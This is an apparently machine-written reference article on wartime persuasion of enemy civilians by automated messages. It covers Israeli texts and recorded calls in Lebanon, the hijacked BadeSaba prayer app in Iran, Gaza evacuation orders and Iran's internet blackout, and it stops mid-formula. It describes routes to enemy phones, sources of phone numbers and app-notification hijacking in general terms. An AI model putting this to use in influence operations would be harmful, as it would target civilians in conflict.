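# Automated Persuasion of Enemy Civilians in Wartime

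## What it means to persuade enemy civilians in wartime

In automated persuasion of enemy civilians, one party to a war uses machines to write, target or send messages that try to change what civilians on the other side feel, believe or do. Armies tried to persuade enemy civilians with leaflets and radio long before mobile phones existed. With phones, they can reach people individually, at home, within minutes of deciding to. Language models (AI systems that write and converse in ordinary language) could in principle write a different message for each person.

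In September 2024, as Israel stepped up its bombing of Lebanon, a Beirut resident named Khaled received a text from a hidden number. It told anyone in a building that held weapons of Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese armed group, to distance themselves “from the village until further notice”, according to a report by the news agency AFP in New Straits Times (2024). The text referred to a village, although Khaled lives in the capital. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Lebanese media quoted nearly the same sentence that week from texts other people had received.

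Accounts differ on what the sender wanted. An Israeli military official told CNN, in a report that Egypt Independent republished, that the military was giving advance warning so that people would leave houses containing missiles. Lebanon's state news agency called the phone warnings part of a "psychological war", according to Ahram Online's *Lebanese official media* (2024), and the Lebanese digital rights group SMEX described them similarly. Both accounts may be right, and distinguishing between them requires some vocabulary and some knowledge of the wars in which such messages appear.

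### Five conflicts

The war in Gaza began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed the territory, attacked Israel. Israel responded with bombing and a ground invasion. A ceasefire took effect on 10 October 2025, but Israeli attacks have continued.

Hezbollah opened fire on Israel from Lebanon on 8 October 2023, and Israel invaded southern Lebanon a year later. A November 2024 truce ended on 2 March 2026, when major fighting resumed. Another ceasefire began on 16 April 2026, but Israeli airstrikes have continued.

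Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. That war goes on.

Israel and Iran fought for twelve days in June 2025, after Israel attacked Iranian military and nuclear sites. The United States also bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. A ceasefire that began on 8 April collapsed on 8 July, and the conflict had not ended by early December.

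### Terms

A psychological operation is a planned use of messages by a party to a conflict to change what a chosen audience feels, believes or does. Military definitions are similar. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations* (2014) defines them as planned efforts, through communication or other methods, to influence how an approved audience sees a situation, what attitudes it holds and how it behaves, in order to further political and military aims. The British government's page for the doctrine (AJP-3.10.1) now marks that edition as withdrawn, but its basic terms remain useful. The American definition, in the Department of War's memorandum *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025), adds emotions and motives. The memorandum restored a name the Pentagon had dropped in 2010, partly because of its bad connotations.

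Under both definitions, the message can be true and the audience can include civilians. A truthful evacuation notice can therefore be a psychological operation if a military planned it to change behaviour in a way that serves its objectives. The dispute over Khaled's text is mostly about motive, and calling the text "psychological" does not establish whether the sender meant to protect Khaled.

"Influence operation" is a wider term. The Carnegie Endowment paper *What Makes An Influence Operation Malign* applies it to any organized attempt to affect an audience or outcome for a specific aim, including attempts by advertisers and celebrities. Between countries, it usually means a coordinated campaign, open or covert, to shape opinion or behaviour abroad, which can happen in peacetime and without soldiers.

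Enemy civilians are non-fighters who live in territory that the other side holds or governs. "Enemy" refers to where they live, not their loyalties, and many recipients in Iran or Lebanon dislike the people who rule them. Under the definition in *Civilian person*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), anyone whose status is in doubt in an international armed conflict counts as a civilian, and a civilian population keeps its civilian character even if some individuals within it are not civilians. The audience for a text to every phone in a Lebanese town is therefore still a civilian population, though it may well include members of Hezbollah.

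Doctrine also classifies messages by what they reveal about their source. In the British additions to the NATO text, "white" operations acknowledge the sponsor, "grey" ones do not specifically reveal the source, and "black" ones appear to come from someone else.

Real cases fit these categories only loosely. Khaled's text did not name its sender, but Israel's chief military spokesman had publicly announced that messages with such warnings were coming, so anyone who had heard the announcement could guess the sender.

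On the first morning of the 2026 war with Iran, users of BadeSaba, a prayer-time app, received a burst of notifications beginning “Help has arrived”. Schneier's *Hacked App Part of US/Israeli Propaganda Campaign Against Iran* quotes *Wired*'s report that no party had claimed responsibility. A senior Israeli official later said that Israel had hacked the app, according to Michigan Public's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026). This case is harder to classify. The notifications named no sender, which makes them grey propaganda, but they arrived through an app whose publisher had not written them, which brings them closer to black propaganda.

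### Four purposes

A sender may want to warn civilians, frighten them, recruit them or turn them against their government. The sender wants a different response in each case, so each purpose needs its own measure of success.

A warning succeeds when people move out of danger. It is also the only purpose of persuasion with a basis in the law of war, which requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. ABC News' *Israel's airstrike warnings terrify and confuse Lebanese civilians*, an Associated Press report from autumn 2024, describes a call that may have saved the family of a man named Shreif by waking them before a strike destroyed their building.

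A message meant to frighten may ask for no action. In Israel, the cybersecurity reporter Omer Benjakob wrote about fake social media accounts that looked like an Iranian campaign. His wife then received a memorial candle at her office, and someone told him on WhatsApp that she would need it if he did not stop. He believes that Iran recruited Israelis to deliver the threat. An Israeli official told NPR that after bombing Tehran's Evin prison in 2025, Israel sent Iranian officials videos of the strike to show them they were weaker than they thought. The method would work just as well on anyone else with a phone.

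In recruitment, the sender asks the recipient to do something for the sender. Israeli authorities say that Iran has used the messaging app Telegram to enlist dozens of Israelis, most of them for pay, to light fires or paint antigovernment graffiti. Dominican Republic Post's *Suspected Israeli online operations cause alarm in Iran and Lebanon* (2026) also describes a suspected Israeli search for informants through social media.

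Turning people against their government is the most ambitious of the four. The BadeSaba notifications called for a "People's Army" to defend "Iranian brothers", according to an assessment by the cyber intelligence firm Flashpoint that Gerut (2026) cites in *Fortune*. But the Israeli official who acknowledged the hack said the aim was to get soldiers to defect. BadeSaba is a prayer app and can't separate soldiers from other users, so civilians also received a message that its sender may have meant for soldiers.

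One text can serve several of these purposes. On the day of the Lebanese phone warnings, the Israeli military's Arabic-language spokesman, Avichay Adraee, posted appeals to villagers, which The Jewish Press (2024) reproduced. He told residents to leave houses where Hezbollah stored weapons because raids were about to begin. He also said that Hezbollah was lying to its own supporters and cared more for its rockets and drones than for them. A villager could obey the warning to leave without accepting any of the political argument about Hezbollah.

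Khaled's text raises a subtler difficulty because its instruction depends on a fact the recipient may be unable to check. An animated Israeli video from the same campaign, which the Associated Press described, unintentionally illustrates this. In it, an elderly woman finds rockets under her couch and behind her shower curtain, and the narrator asks, “Didn't you know?” If residents may not know what is in their own homes, a text addressed to people near hidden weapons is in practice addressed to everybody. A cautious reader will leave, while someone who knows of no weapons and has nowhere to go may reasonably stay, though both will worry.

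A sincere warning of an airstrike frightens people, and may have to frighten them to work, so the fear a message causes is poor evidence of the sender's purpose. Better evidence is whether the message names a place and time that people can act on, whether an attack follows, and what else the message says. Even this evidence only supports an inference about motive, and a sender can have two motives for the same message.

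### Three levels of automation

"Automated" covers any message that a machine sends, chooses or writes, from a recorded call to text composed by a language model. Three levels of automation are worth separating because their costs and risks differ.

At level one, a machine sends the same text or recording to many people. Lebanon's information minister, Ziad Makary, described uniform and random messages to citizens in Beirut and elsewhere. Staff in his office answered a landline call and heard a recording telling them to evacuate. The oddities in the Lebanese case seem to result from bulk sending. Khaled, for example, was in Beirut but was told to leave the village, which someone writing to him personally would not have told him to do.

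At level two, a machine also selects the recipients, for instance by location, phone records or what people have posted online. The text may still be the same for everyone. A campaign is not at this level if a human officer chooses the audience, for example by picking a district or a popular app. Israel reportedly has software that combines traffic-camera footage with billions of other data points, but the reports concern targets for strikes, and NPR could not confirm them independently. They are not evidence that the same software picks people to text.

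At level three, a machine writes the message or carries on the conversation. A language model could adapt an appeal to one person's age, town and worries, then answer that person's reply. Levels two and three can occur separately, since software could write messages for recipients it did not select, or select recipients for a message that a person wrote.

Most documented wartime cases are at level one. The closest example to level three is a set of AI-generated images of the Evin bombing. Researchers who published with the digital rights group Citizen Lab found evidence suggesting that Israel had spread the images through fake Twitter accounts to encourage a revolt, which an Israeli official denied. But everyone saw the same images, and the account doesn't describe a machine replying to anyone. The threat to Benjakob was highly personal, but it required a person to deliver a candle.

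### From sending to acting

A count of messages sent reveals little about what they achieved. Four quantities stand between a message and its result:

people who act because of a message = people targeted × share reached × share who read it × change in the probability of acting

Each share applies to the people who remain after the previous step. The final term compares readers with similar people who did not get the message, and researchers usually report it in percentage points.

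Suppose a military targets 1,000,000 people with a text telling them to leave a city. The text reaches 60% of them, and half of those read it, which leaves 300,000 readers. If 30% of these readers would have left anyway because they could hear the bombing, and 32% leave after reading the text, then the text increases departures by 2 percentage points, or 6,000 people.

An observer who counted departures among readers would find 96,000. Crediting the text with all of them would overstate its effect by a factor of 16. This error is easy to make in a war because the messages arrive at the same time as bombs, television news and the sight of neighbours packing their cars.

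In the invented example, perfect delivery and perfect attention would raise the result from 6,000 to 20,000. To exceed that, the sender must target more people or write something more convincing. Cheap bulk sending makes it easier to target more people. If language models make messages more persuasive, the gain would have to appear as a larger share of recipients who read them or a larger share of readers who are persuaded.

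How large the last term must be depends on the purpose. With the same 300,000 readers, a change of one thousandth of a percentage point yields three people. An evacuation that moved three people would have failed, but an intelligence service might be very pleased with three new informants. In an uprising, each person's willingness to go into the street depends on how many others are already there, which the simple chain leaves out. It also leaves out people who hear of a message from a neighbour. The last term can be negative if a message from the enemy makes people more determined not to do what it asks. *Residents receiving messages and calls from Israel urging them to stay away* (L'Orient Today, 2024) reports that a caller told a civil defence centre in the southern Lebanese town of Jwayya to evacuate, and that an official there said its staff would carry on with their missions. This one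 statement doesn't show whether the call hardened their resolve or made no difference.

Public evidence usually covers only the early terms, such as reach. In *Information warfare in Iran*, Olejnik (2026) calls push notifications a more effective delivery mechanism than leaflets from aircraft. That is plausible as a claim about reach, because a notification goes directly to a person's phone, while wind can blow leaflets off target. It does not show that the messages persuaded anyone. BadeSaba had more than 5 million downloads, but that figure does not show how many phones still had the app that morning or how many owners read the alerts. Even a full record of taps and views would measure only engagement, meaning an observable response such as a click or a reply. A person can open an alert out of alarm or curiosity and then do what they would have done without it.

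## How a message reaches a phone in enemy territory

How many people a message reaches depends first on its route. The five main routes for a sender abroad are bulk texts, recorded calls, messaging apps, paid advertisements and notifications from a hacked app.

| Route | What the sender needs | Whom the recipient sees as the sender | What the sender learns | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk text | Phone numbers, and a company or network that will carry the texts | A number or short name, either of which may be false | Sometimes that the text arrived; any replies | Operators' filters; a phone with no power or signal |
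| Recorded call | Phone numbers, and a phone company that will pass on the calls | A number, possibly false, or no number | Whether someone answered, for how long, and any key they pressed | Blocking by number or country; a dead line; nobody at home |
| Messaging app | Phone numbers or usernames, and accounts on the app | A name and photo of the sender's choosing | Often whether the message arrived and whether the recipient opened it | The app company closing accounts; privacy settings; a state blocking the app |
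| Paid advertisement | An advertising account and money | The name on the advertiser's account | Totals of views and clicks, usually without names | The platform's review; ad blockers; a state blocking the platform |
| Hijacked app notification | Control of the system that sends the app's alerts | The app itself | Possibly how many alerts arrived and how many people tapped them | The developer regaining control; muted notifications; no internet |

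### Texts and recorded calls

A bulk text usually goes from the sender to a messaging company, which passes it to the recipient's mobile operator. Banks and shops use this route every day, so an operator can't close it without blocking their texts too. The name at the top of a text is weak evidence of who sent it. Salem reported in *‘Wait for death’* that during the 2026 war with Iran, phones in the United Arab Emirates received a security alert from "MOI" that the Ministry of Interior had not sent.

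If a phone is off, the operator normally stores the text and delivers it when the phone reconnects. The delay hardly matters for an advertisement, but a warning may arrive after the strike. A recorded call works only if the phone is on and someone picks up. But it can wake people at night, it works for those who can't read, and the sender finds out at once whether anyone answered.

### Lebanon, 23 September 2024

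Israel used both routes in Lebanon on 23 September 2024, as well as WhatsApp calls. One text arrived at about 8:20 a.m., according to Al Jazeera's *‘Get away from Hezbollah’*, and the bombing began within hours. Other people answered a mobile or landline and heard a recording. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a Reuters report that some residents of the south received a more precise instruction to keep one kilometre away from Hezbollah posts. Some recipients saw a Lebanese number, some saw a foreign one, and others saw no number.

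The number of calls is uncertain, although both published figures come from the same man on the same day. Imad Kreidieh runs Ogero, the state company that manages Lebanon's telecoms infrastructure. SMEX noted that he told *The Guardian* that around 60,000 recorded calls had reached various parts of the country. Reuters' *Lebanon's Ogero head reports more than 80,000 suspected Israeli call attempts* (2024) gives his figure as more than 80,000 "suspected Israeli call attempts". ABC News later described these as 80,000 calls that Israel had made. Some attempts may have gone unheard, so the higher figure is an upper limit on the calls people heard. Kreidieh may also have given the lower figure earlier in the day. Neither figure includes the texts.

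Lebanon blocks calls from Israel, but Kreidieh said the recorded calls came through international phone companies and mostly appeared to come from a friendly country. He said the technique was old and that Israel had used it in the 2006 war. In his view, the calls bypassed the block without breaching the network, and the telecommunications ministry agreed.

Abdel-Munem Youssef, a former head of Ogero, disagreed. He told Al Majalla, in *Could Israel cut off Lebanon's internet and telecoms?* (2024), that nobody could send messages to phones on Lebanon's two mobile networks, Alfa and Touch, without hacking the ministry's main network. This is too strong as a general claim, because foreign companies routinely text mobile phones without hacking anything. But two Israeli intelligence officers also said Israel had hacked Lebanon's telecoms systems to send the calls and texts, according to The New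 York Times' *How was Israel able to send text messages to people in Lebanon*.

All these people have reasons to slant their accounts. Kreidieh was defending his own company, Youssef was criticizing his successors, and intelligence officers may want an enemy to think they can break in anywhere. The accounts may also describe different messages. Recordings could have come in through ordinary international lines while some of the texts came through a hacked system.

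### Where the phone numbers came from

A sender who can get calls into a network still needs to know which numbers to dial. On the day of the calls, Al Jazeera's correspondent in Beirut, Mazen Ibrahim, said nobody knew whether Israel had got the numbers from leaked data or from a hack. Later accounts offer several explanations but little proof.

The simplest way to get phone numbers needs no spying. Landline numbers in Lebanon begin with a regional code, so a caller can target the south by choosing its code, and a computer can generate mobile numbers at random. Numbers may also come from commercial lists. SMEX pointed to press reports that Alfa and Touch had sold customer data to advertising agencies, and suggested that the texts might have been sent through platforms these agencies use to promote shops. Its technical team also described interception, in which a drone flying between phones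 and a mast collects the number of every phone connected to that mast.

Elijah Magnier, a conflict analyst, told Al Jazeera that Israel had hacked Lebanese networks long before October 2023 and could contact anyone in the south. His claim is consistent with a 2018 complaint by Lebanon's representative at the United Nations, who accused Israel of hacking mobile lines to send recorded messages to villagers in Kafr Kila. Neither statement shows which list of phone numbers Israel used in 2024.

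The text about a village that reached Khaled in Beirut suggests that the list was crude, or that the sender made little use of it. L'Orient Today's *New suspicious evacuation calls trigger panic in several regions in Lebanon* (2024) reports that later that autumn a woman in central Beirut received a recorded evacuation call at night. It came to a landline number she had registered while living near the city's southern suburbs, which Israel was bombing. The caller seems to have had an old subscriber record. But the security forces had not identified the caller, and no bombing followed that wave of calls, so the record may not have been Israel's.

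### Messaging apps and advertisements

SMEX considers WhatsApp and Telegram easier for a foreign sender to use than ordinary texts because accounts are easy to create. The apps can also give the sender much more information. SMEX reported, without publishing its evidence, that Israel set up a website linking to a WhatsApp group that falsely offered rescue services. Anyone who joined such a group would give its administrator their phone number and a strong hint that they were in trouble. If they asked for help, they would probably give their location too.

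Governments can block an app. During the June 2025 war, Iran reportedly blocked WhatsApp, Instagram and the Apple and Google app stores, according to Security Boulevard's *Iran Reduces Internet Access After Israeli Airstrikes, Cyberattacks* (2025). Iran had also urged people to delete WhatsApp, alleging that it gathered information for Israel. According to Value the Markets' *Iran asks its people to delete WhatsApp from their devices*, WhatsApp called such reports false and said it feared they would become an excuse to block its services "at a time when people need them the most".

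A sender who buys an online advertisement needs no phone numbers. The advertiser describes an audience, such as adults in one city, and the platform shows the advertisement to those people. Press accounts of the Lebanese calls and of the hacked prayer app in Iran mention no such advertisements, and the closest thing in either case is SMEX's theory about advertising agencies. Platforms usually review an advertisement before they show it, so advertisements are poorly suited to urgent warnings. They would suit recruitment better, since a recruiter can wait for the few people who click.

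### The BadeSaba notifications

Whoever controls an app's alert system can reach every connected phone that has the app and allows its notifications. This made BadeSaba an attractive target. The app combines a calendar with prayer times, a compass that points towards Mecca, and five daily notifications that remind users to pray, according to J-Wire's *Millions receive defection alert after Iranian app hacked*. Its users therefore expected regular alerts from it.

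The first US and Israeli strikes hit Iran on the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the tenth day of Ramadan. At 9:52 Tehran time, shortly after the first explosions, BadeSaba sent the alert "Help has arrived". More alerts followed over about 30 minutes, all in Persian, calling on soldiers to lay down their weapons and join the people, and promising them amnesty. One announced that it was "time for reckoning", according to Reuters. Olejnik noticed that the wording closely followed President Trump's public promise of immunity for those who gave up and consequences for those who did not. Several Iranian news sites were hacked or went offline the same day, and some displayed claims that the security forces had suffered a crippling blow, so a user who looked for confirmation of the alerts could have found similar messages.

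*The Wall Street Journal* reported that day that Israel was responsible, citing sources close to the matter. An Israeli official later confirmed this anonymously to NPR, according to Michigan Public. Israel has not explained how it got in, but it may have entered through the developer's own servers or through an outside company that delivers alerts for many apps. Schneier and Olejnik both infer from the timing that the hackers had access before the war, and Olejnik guesses they had it for weeks or months. Neither had inspected the systems, but it is hard to see how anyone could have found a way in, written the messages and sent them within minutes of the first explosion.

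Most reports put the audience at more than 5 million downloads, while Olejnik gives 37 million installs. The lower figure counts only Google Play downloads, according to LaPresse's (2026) summary of the *Journal*'s report, so it leaves out the many Iranians who install apps from domestic stores or own iPhones. Google also publishes downloads in broad bands, so "more than 5 million" can mean anything up to 10 million. Olejnik does not say where the 37 million comes from, but it is presumably a running total across all stores.

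If both figures are right, at least 27 million installs came from outside Google Play. That is possible, since running totals often include people who later deleted the app or reinstalled it on a new phone. Claiming 37 million current users, about 40% of Iran's roughly 90 million people, would require much better evidence. No one can be much more precise than "millions of phones", and even that is an estimate of potential reach.

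The alerts went to ordinary users as well as to the soldiers they addressed. Hamid Kashfi, a security researcher who founded the firm DarkCell, told Reuters that hacking BadeSaba was a smart move because government supporters use the app and tend to be more religious. Choosing the app was therefore a rough way of choosing an audience. The app also asks for users' locations, so a sender who had obtained them could in principle have targeted phones near a barracks. Reports describe no such targeting, which would also have reached people living nearby. Sending the alerts to everybody gives soldiers some protection, because a soldier whose commander finds the message on his phone can say that civilians received it too.

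The app may have sent a second round of messages on Sunday 1 March. According to a Flashpoint assessment that Gerut cites, it sent surrender instructions to rank-and-file members of the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, and listed safe places for protesters to gather. This would have been riskier for civilians than the first message, because the security forces could read the list too. But most of the country was offline by then.

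### When the network goes down

Phone networks fail in wars even when no one is trying to block messages. Lebanon's switching equipment needs diesel, which ran short when Israel blockaded the country in 2006. In 2024, Al Majalla reported fears that Israel might bomb the undersea cable that carries Lebanon's internet traffic. In Gaza, fuel shortages and war damage have repeatedly cut off people whom Israel was telling by phone to move. A military that wants to warn civilians by phone therefore has a reason to leave the network intact.

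Iran's blackout in 2026 was mostly deliberate. Doug Madory of Kentik, a firm that analyses internet traffic, recorded a steep drop in Iran's connectivity at 07:06 GMT (10:36 in Tehran) on 28 February and another at 11:47 GMT. The first drop came roughly a quarter of an hour after the BadeSaba alerts ended, so the internet was still on for most users when the alerts arrived. This answers a commenter on Schneier's blog who asked how the alerts could arrive if Iran had turned off the internet.

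Later that day, Iran's connectivity was at 4% of its ordinary level, according to figures from the monitoring group NetBlocks that bne IntelliNews reported in *Iran plunges into near-total internet blackout as US-Israeli strikes continue* (2026). After 100 hours, NetBlocks (2026) put it at 1%. *From War to Sovereignty* (2026), by IODA, a Georgia Tech project that tests whether networks respond to outside signals, gives about 3%.

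These percentages describe connections, not shares of the population. After Iran lifted some restrictions in late May, for example, NetBlocks put connectivity at around 86% of its earlier level, but Kentik found that traffic, the amount of data people moved, was only around 40%, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026).

NetBlocks called the blackout "regime-imposed", and the technical evidence supports this. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found that most of Iran's internet addresses remained visible to the rest of the world even though traffic had vanished. It concluded that Iran had probably filtered the traffic or admitted only approved connections. American action could still explain some of the initial disruption. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs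 of Staff, said that cyber and space operations had disrupted communications in the area.

Iran filtered its network rather than switching it off, so the domestic part kept working. SBS (2026) reported that people could still use a slow national intranet with state-controlled news and messaging. The government could still address its citizens, while foreign senders lost most of their access to them. Iranian media reported that phone lines and texting were also going down, which would have closed the older routes. In April the government introduced "Internet Pro", which gave officials and approved businesses unfiltered access, so the people foreign senders could most easily reach online were now those the government trusted.

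The blackout probably did keep foreign messages out, though nobody has published a count of undelivered messages. It came too late to stop the first BadeSaba alerts. Whether it stopped the Sunday alerts depends on where they were sent from. Alerts from a server abroad would have had to pass through the filter, but alerts from a server inside Iran might have got through. It is also unclear whether the blackout was mainly meant to keep out foreign messages, since Iran had imposed a similar one during nationwide protests in January, before the war began.

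The shutdown also cost about 40 million dollars a day, according to an estimate by the Iranian fact-checking group FactNameh that IODA cites. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that it put civilians at further risk. It even hindered Iran's own hackers, according to an analyst at the security company Palo Alto Networks whom Salem quotes. Iran backed the filter with threats. Index on Censorship (2026) reported that people who merely tried to reach the global internet could face prosecution for "collaborating with the enemy".

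### Filtering and public advice

Lebanon tried the narrower measure of blocking calls from Israel, but the block failed in September 2024 because the calls appeared to come from somewhere else. The telecommunications ministry then said it was moving to a system less vulnerable to disguised calls, though Youssef doubted that it would help. Operators can also trace messages after they are sent. The day before the mass calls, the telecommunications minister, Johnny Corm, announced that the authorities had arrested several people for sending suspicious texts, which suggests that some senders were inside the country.

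Ogero kept blocking suspicious calls that autumn. An official told L'Orient Today that the blocking often worked, but gave no count, and many calls still got through. In one wave, recordings from numbers with Russia's +7 code told people to move 500 metres from their buildings. After a soldier living near a school in Fakeha received one, 13 displaced families left the school and sheltered in their cars. Residents of several buildings in Tripoli also left. Israel did not bomb any of the places that received these calls.

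A perfect filter would have spared those families the trouble, but it would also have blocked the call that may have saved Shreif's family, because software that filters calls by origin can't distinguish a true warning from a false one.

Recipients also struggled to tell whether a call was genuine. A man near Hazmieh, outside Beirut, fled his flat at night without socks, and only afterwards checked the Israeli military's public warnings and found that they concerned a different area. Checking first would have been risky because he did not know how much time he had. Amnesty International found that Israel posted some warnings on social media in the middle of the night, 30 minutes before a strike, and it struck many places with no warning at all. The absence of a public warning therefore did not prove that a call was false. Officials had the same difficulty. The head of the municipality of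 Saadnayel responded to threatening calls by telling people nearby to leave at once "without taking anything with them", according to L'Orient Today's *Saadnayel municipality asks residents to evacuate immediately following threatening calls* (2024).

SMEX advised people not to call back, press keys during a call, open links or join groups run by strangers. This is good advice for keeping information from the sender, since each of those actions would confirm that a number is in use or reveal something about its owner, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to leave home. Makary, the information minister, addressed that question at least indirectly on 23 September, when he told people not to give the messages more attention than they deserved. His ministry in Beirut carried on working as usual, but across the south, Israeli strikes killed more than 180 people within hours of the warnings.

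## Mass warnings and evacuation orders in Gaza

Israel had been sending warnings into Gaza for almost a year when it telephoned people in southern Lebanon in September 2024. Most of the Gaza warnings told people to leave an area before an attack. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF), Israel's military, twice published running totals. The table compares the IDF's count up to 9 January 2024 with the later count in its *Data Regarding Evacuation of Civilian Population Within Gaza* (2024).

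| Type of message | To 9 January 2024 | To 31 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Live phone calls | 79,000 | 100,000 |
| Texts | 13.7 million | 15.5 million |
| Voice recordings | 15 million | 17 million |
| Leaflets | 7.2 million | 9.3 million |

By the end of March, the military had sent 32.5 million texts and recordings, about 14 for each of Gaza's 2.3 million people and about 325 for every live call. It sent most of the texts early in the war. It sent about 146,000 texts a day until 9 January and about 22,000 a day over the next twelve weeks.

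The totals are approximate and may not all count the same thing. In early December 2023 the military claimed to have sent about 15 million texts, according to NPR's *Israel's map and evacuation messages for Gaza are adding to the chaos*. That is more than the military's own count for the following month. The totals also cover only messages sent, and nobody has published a figure for how many arrived.

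The military does not appear to have published a later overall total. The IDF's *Why are Civilians Evacuating South From Gaza City?* (2025) lists voice messages, leaflets, texts and phone calls for its September 2025 operation in the city but gives no numbers. The Jerusalem Post reported that the military had needed fewer messages after 2023 because people who had seen the invasion of northern Gaza left faster after a general warning.

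Unit 504, a branch of military intelligence that specializes in human sources, ran the calls and texts. It also used its live calls to gather information about Hamas, according to The Jewish Link. By September 2025 it shared the work with a Population Warning Department in the army's Southern Command. A leaflet from that operation, reproduced by Israel National News, gave a phone number for reporting Hamas attempts to stop people from leaving, so it could also bring in intelligence.

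### The numbered blocks

On 13 October 2023, in its first mass evacuation order, Israel told about 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to move south of the Wadi Gaza riverbed within 24 hours. In *No Place Under Heaven* (2025), the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem counted at least 161 evacuation orders by October 2025.

The early orders covered huge areas. On 1 December 2023, after the United States had pressed Israel to do more to protect civilians, the military published an online map that divided Gaza into more than 600 numbered blocks. Residents had to find their block on the map, remember its number and check the military's announcements for it. The map could show phone users which block they were in, but only if they had an internet connection.

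This system let the military send one message to everybody without knowing who lived where. Recipients had to work out whether it applied to them with little electricity and a poor signal, often in a place they had only just fled to.

BBC journalists found errors or inconsistencies in 17 of 26 separate warnings issued since 1 December, which they had compiled from hundreds of posts on the military's Arabic-language accounts and from photographs of leaflets. In 12 warnings, the text named blocks or neighbourhoods that were not shaded on the map, and in nine the map shaded areas that the text did not name. In 10, the shading cut a block in two. In seven, arrows meant to point towards safety pointed to areas that were also under evacuation. Nine of the 26 used no block numbers at all.

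The military told the BBC that the text of its posts was clear enough and that the arrows obviously showed only a general direction. Clear text doesn't help people who are forwarded only the map, or who don't know that the text overrides it. In January 2024 Israel's lawyers showed one of these warnings to the International Court of Justice as evidence of the care Israel took. The warning's text listed blocks 55 and 99, but its map shaded neither.

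Heba Usrof lived in Block 55 in Khan Younis. An earlier evacuation list she checked stopped at Block 54. She told NPR that strikes then hit next to her house on two consecutive days, and that a soldier phoned a neighbour and told him to get everyone out. She moved to Rafah, where she shared a flat with 60 other people.

The BBC could not collect recorded calls, so its error rate applies only to posts and leaflets. But several people told NPR they had received recordings that listed zones other than their own. Many left anyway, although the block system was supposed to spare people outside the listed zones from having to leave.

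The military corrected some mistakes, but others persisted. Human Rights Watch's *Annotated graphic of screenshots of evacuation orders shared on X/Twitter* shows an order of 3 December 2023 whose map confused two parts of Rafah, and a correction about eight hours later. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), a research group that uses public posts, videos and satellite images, studied the orders issued from January to July 2025. Its *Analysis of Forced Displacement Through Evacuation Orders in Gaza* (2025) found the same mismatches between text and map a year and a half after the system began.

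### An order reaches Nuseirat

In December 2023 Saleh, a tech entrepreneur from Gaza City, was sheltering with his children and in-laws in Nuseirat, in central Gaza. They had no electricity or phone signal, and the internet was often down. He saw people fleeing a school under shellfire, but no warning had reached him. Then he found someone whose SIM card could connect to Egyptian and Israeli networks, and came across an evacuation order on an Israeli government Facebook page.

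The order listed blocks 2220 to 2225. Nobody in the family knew which block they were in, and they had what Saleh called a "big argument". He messaged his wife, Amani, who was in Britain and could open the military's master map. She found his block, but the map attached to the order split it in two. The BBC later found that the attached map had also merged all six blocks into one, labelled 2220.

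Saleh left with the children. Some of the family stayed until the fighting got worse. The order reached them only through a borrowed connection and a relative abroad, after Saleh had seen people killed nearby. It is hard to say, perhaps even for him, how much the order contributed to his decision.

The Abdu family, 32 people who had also fled Gaza City, received a leaflet that month. It named neighbourhoods instead of blocks. The family couldn't find most of these neighbourhoods, and the BBC couldn't find all of them. The family argued for two days in a WhatsApp group. Some of them followed the instruction to go to shelters in Deir al-Balah, felt unsafe there and came back. Satellite data later showed that the part of Deir al-Balah they had gone to came under heavier attack in that period than the area they had left.

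### Who left Gaza City

The best-documented response to a single order comes from Gaza City in 2025. Israeli officials spent weeks urging about a million residents to leave, but by 9 September only about 100,000 had gone, according to The Jerusalem Post. That morning the military told the entire city to evacuate, as Shurafa, Magdy and Lidman (2025) reported in *Israeli military urges full evacuation of Gaza City*. The military followed the order with leaflets, texts, recordings and some live calls. The full ground invasion began on 16 September.

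The Israeli military estimated that 250,000 people had left Gaza City by about 13 September, according to Nova News' *Israeli military reports 250 000 evacuated from Gaza City amid intensified operations*. The estimate passed 550,000 by 21 September. Long War Journal's *More than 600,000 Gazans have evacuated Gaza City amid growing IDF offensive* (2025) reported that it had passed 640,000 by 23 September. The Jerusalem Post (2025) later put it at about 900,000, with 100,000 to 200,000 people still in the city.

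On these figures, about 37,000 people a day left between 9 and 13 September, before the ground invasion, and about the same number left each day over the following eight days. This is consistent with the city-wide order and the personal messages having led people to leave, but the figures are too rough to be strong evidence. The military has no precise way of counting, and according to a later account in The Jerusalem Post, the rise to 250,000 happened in late August and early September. The head of Al-Shifa hospital said at the time that only a small number of people had managed to reach the south.

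The military also intensified its bombing in those days. It began attacking high-rise buildings in the city on 5 September, and on 10 September it announced that the number of recent air attacks there had risen to 360, from a few dozen or fewer in earlier months. Gaza's health ministry recorded 499 deaths across the territory between 3 and 10 September, according to *Humanitarian Situation Update 321* (2025) from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office.

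People could believe an evacuation warning and still stay behind. Amnesty International's *Catastrophic wave of mass displacement under inhumane conditions* (2025) describes people who could not pay for transport, and disabled and older people who had nobody left to help them. Others had heard that the south was full. Some who went there found no shelter and returned to Gaza City. B'Tselem found similar reasons a year earlier among the more than 400,000 people who had stayed in or returned to the north despite repeated orders.

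Mosques also broadcast messages on 13 October 2023 telling residents to stay put, Reuters (2023) reported. In September 2025, leaflets that falsely announced a humanitarian zone inside Gaza City circulated online. The military blamed Hamas for the leaflets and also accused it of physically stopping people from leaving. If Hamas did stop people, some of those who appear to have ignored the order were unable to leave.

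### Counting the displaced through Facebook

Researchers at Oxford found a way to estimate movements in Gaza day by day without relying on either side. Facebook lets advertisers see roughly how many of its users are in a given place. Darin, Kashyap and Leasure (2026), in *Leveraging High-Frequency Digital Data to Analyze Forced Displacement Dynamics*, collected these counts daily for six places in Gaza from 7 October 2023 to 15 May 2024 and used them to represent its five governorates, or districts. They then converted users into people:

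adults in a district = Facebook users in that district × (adults in Gaza ÷ Facebook users in Gaza)

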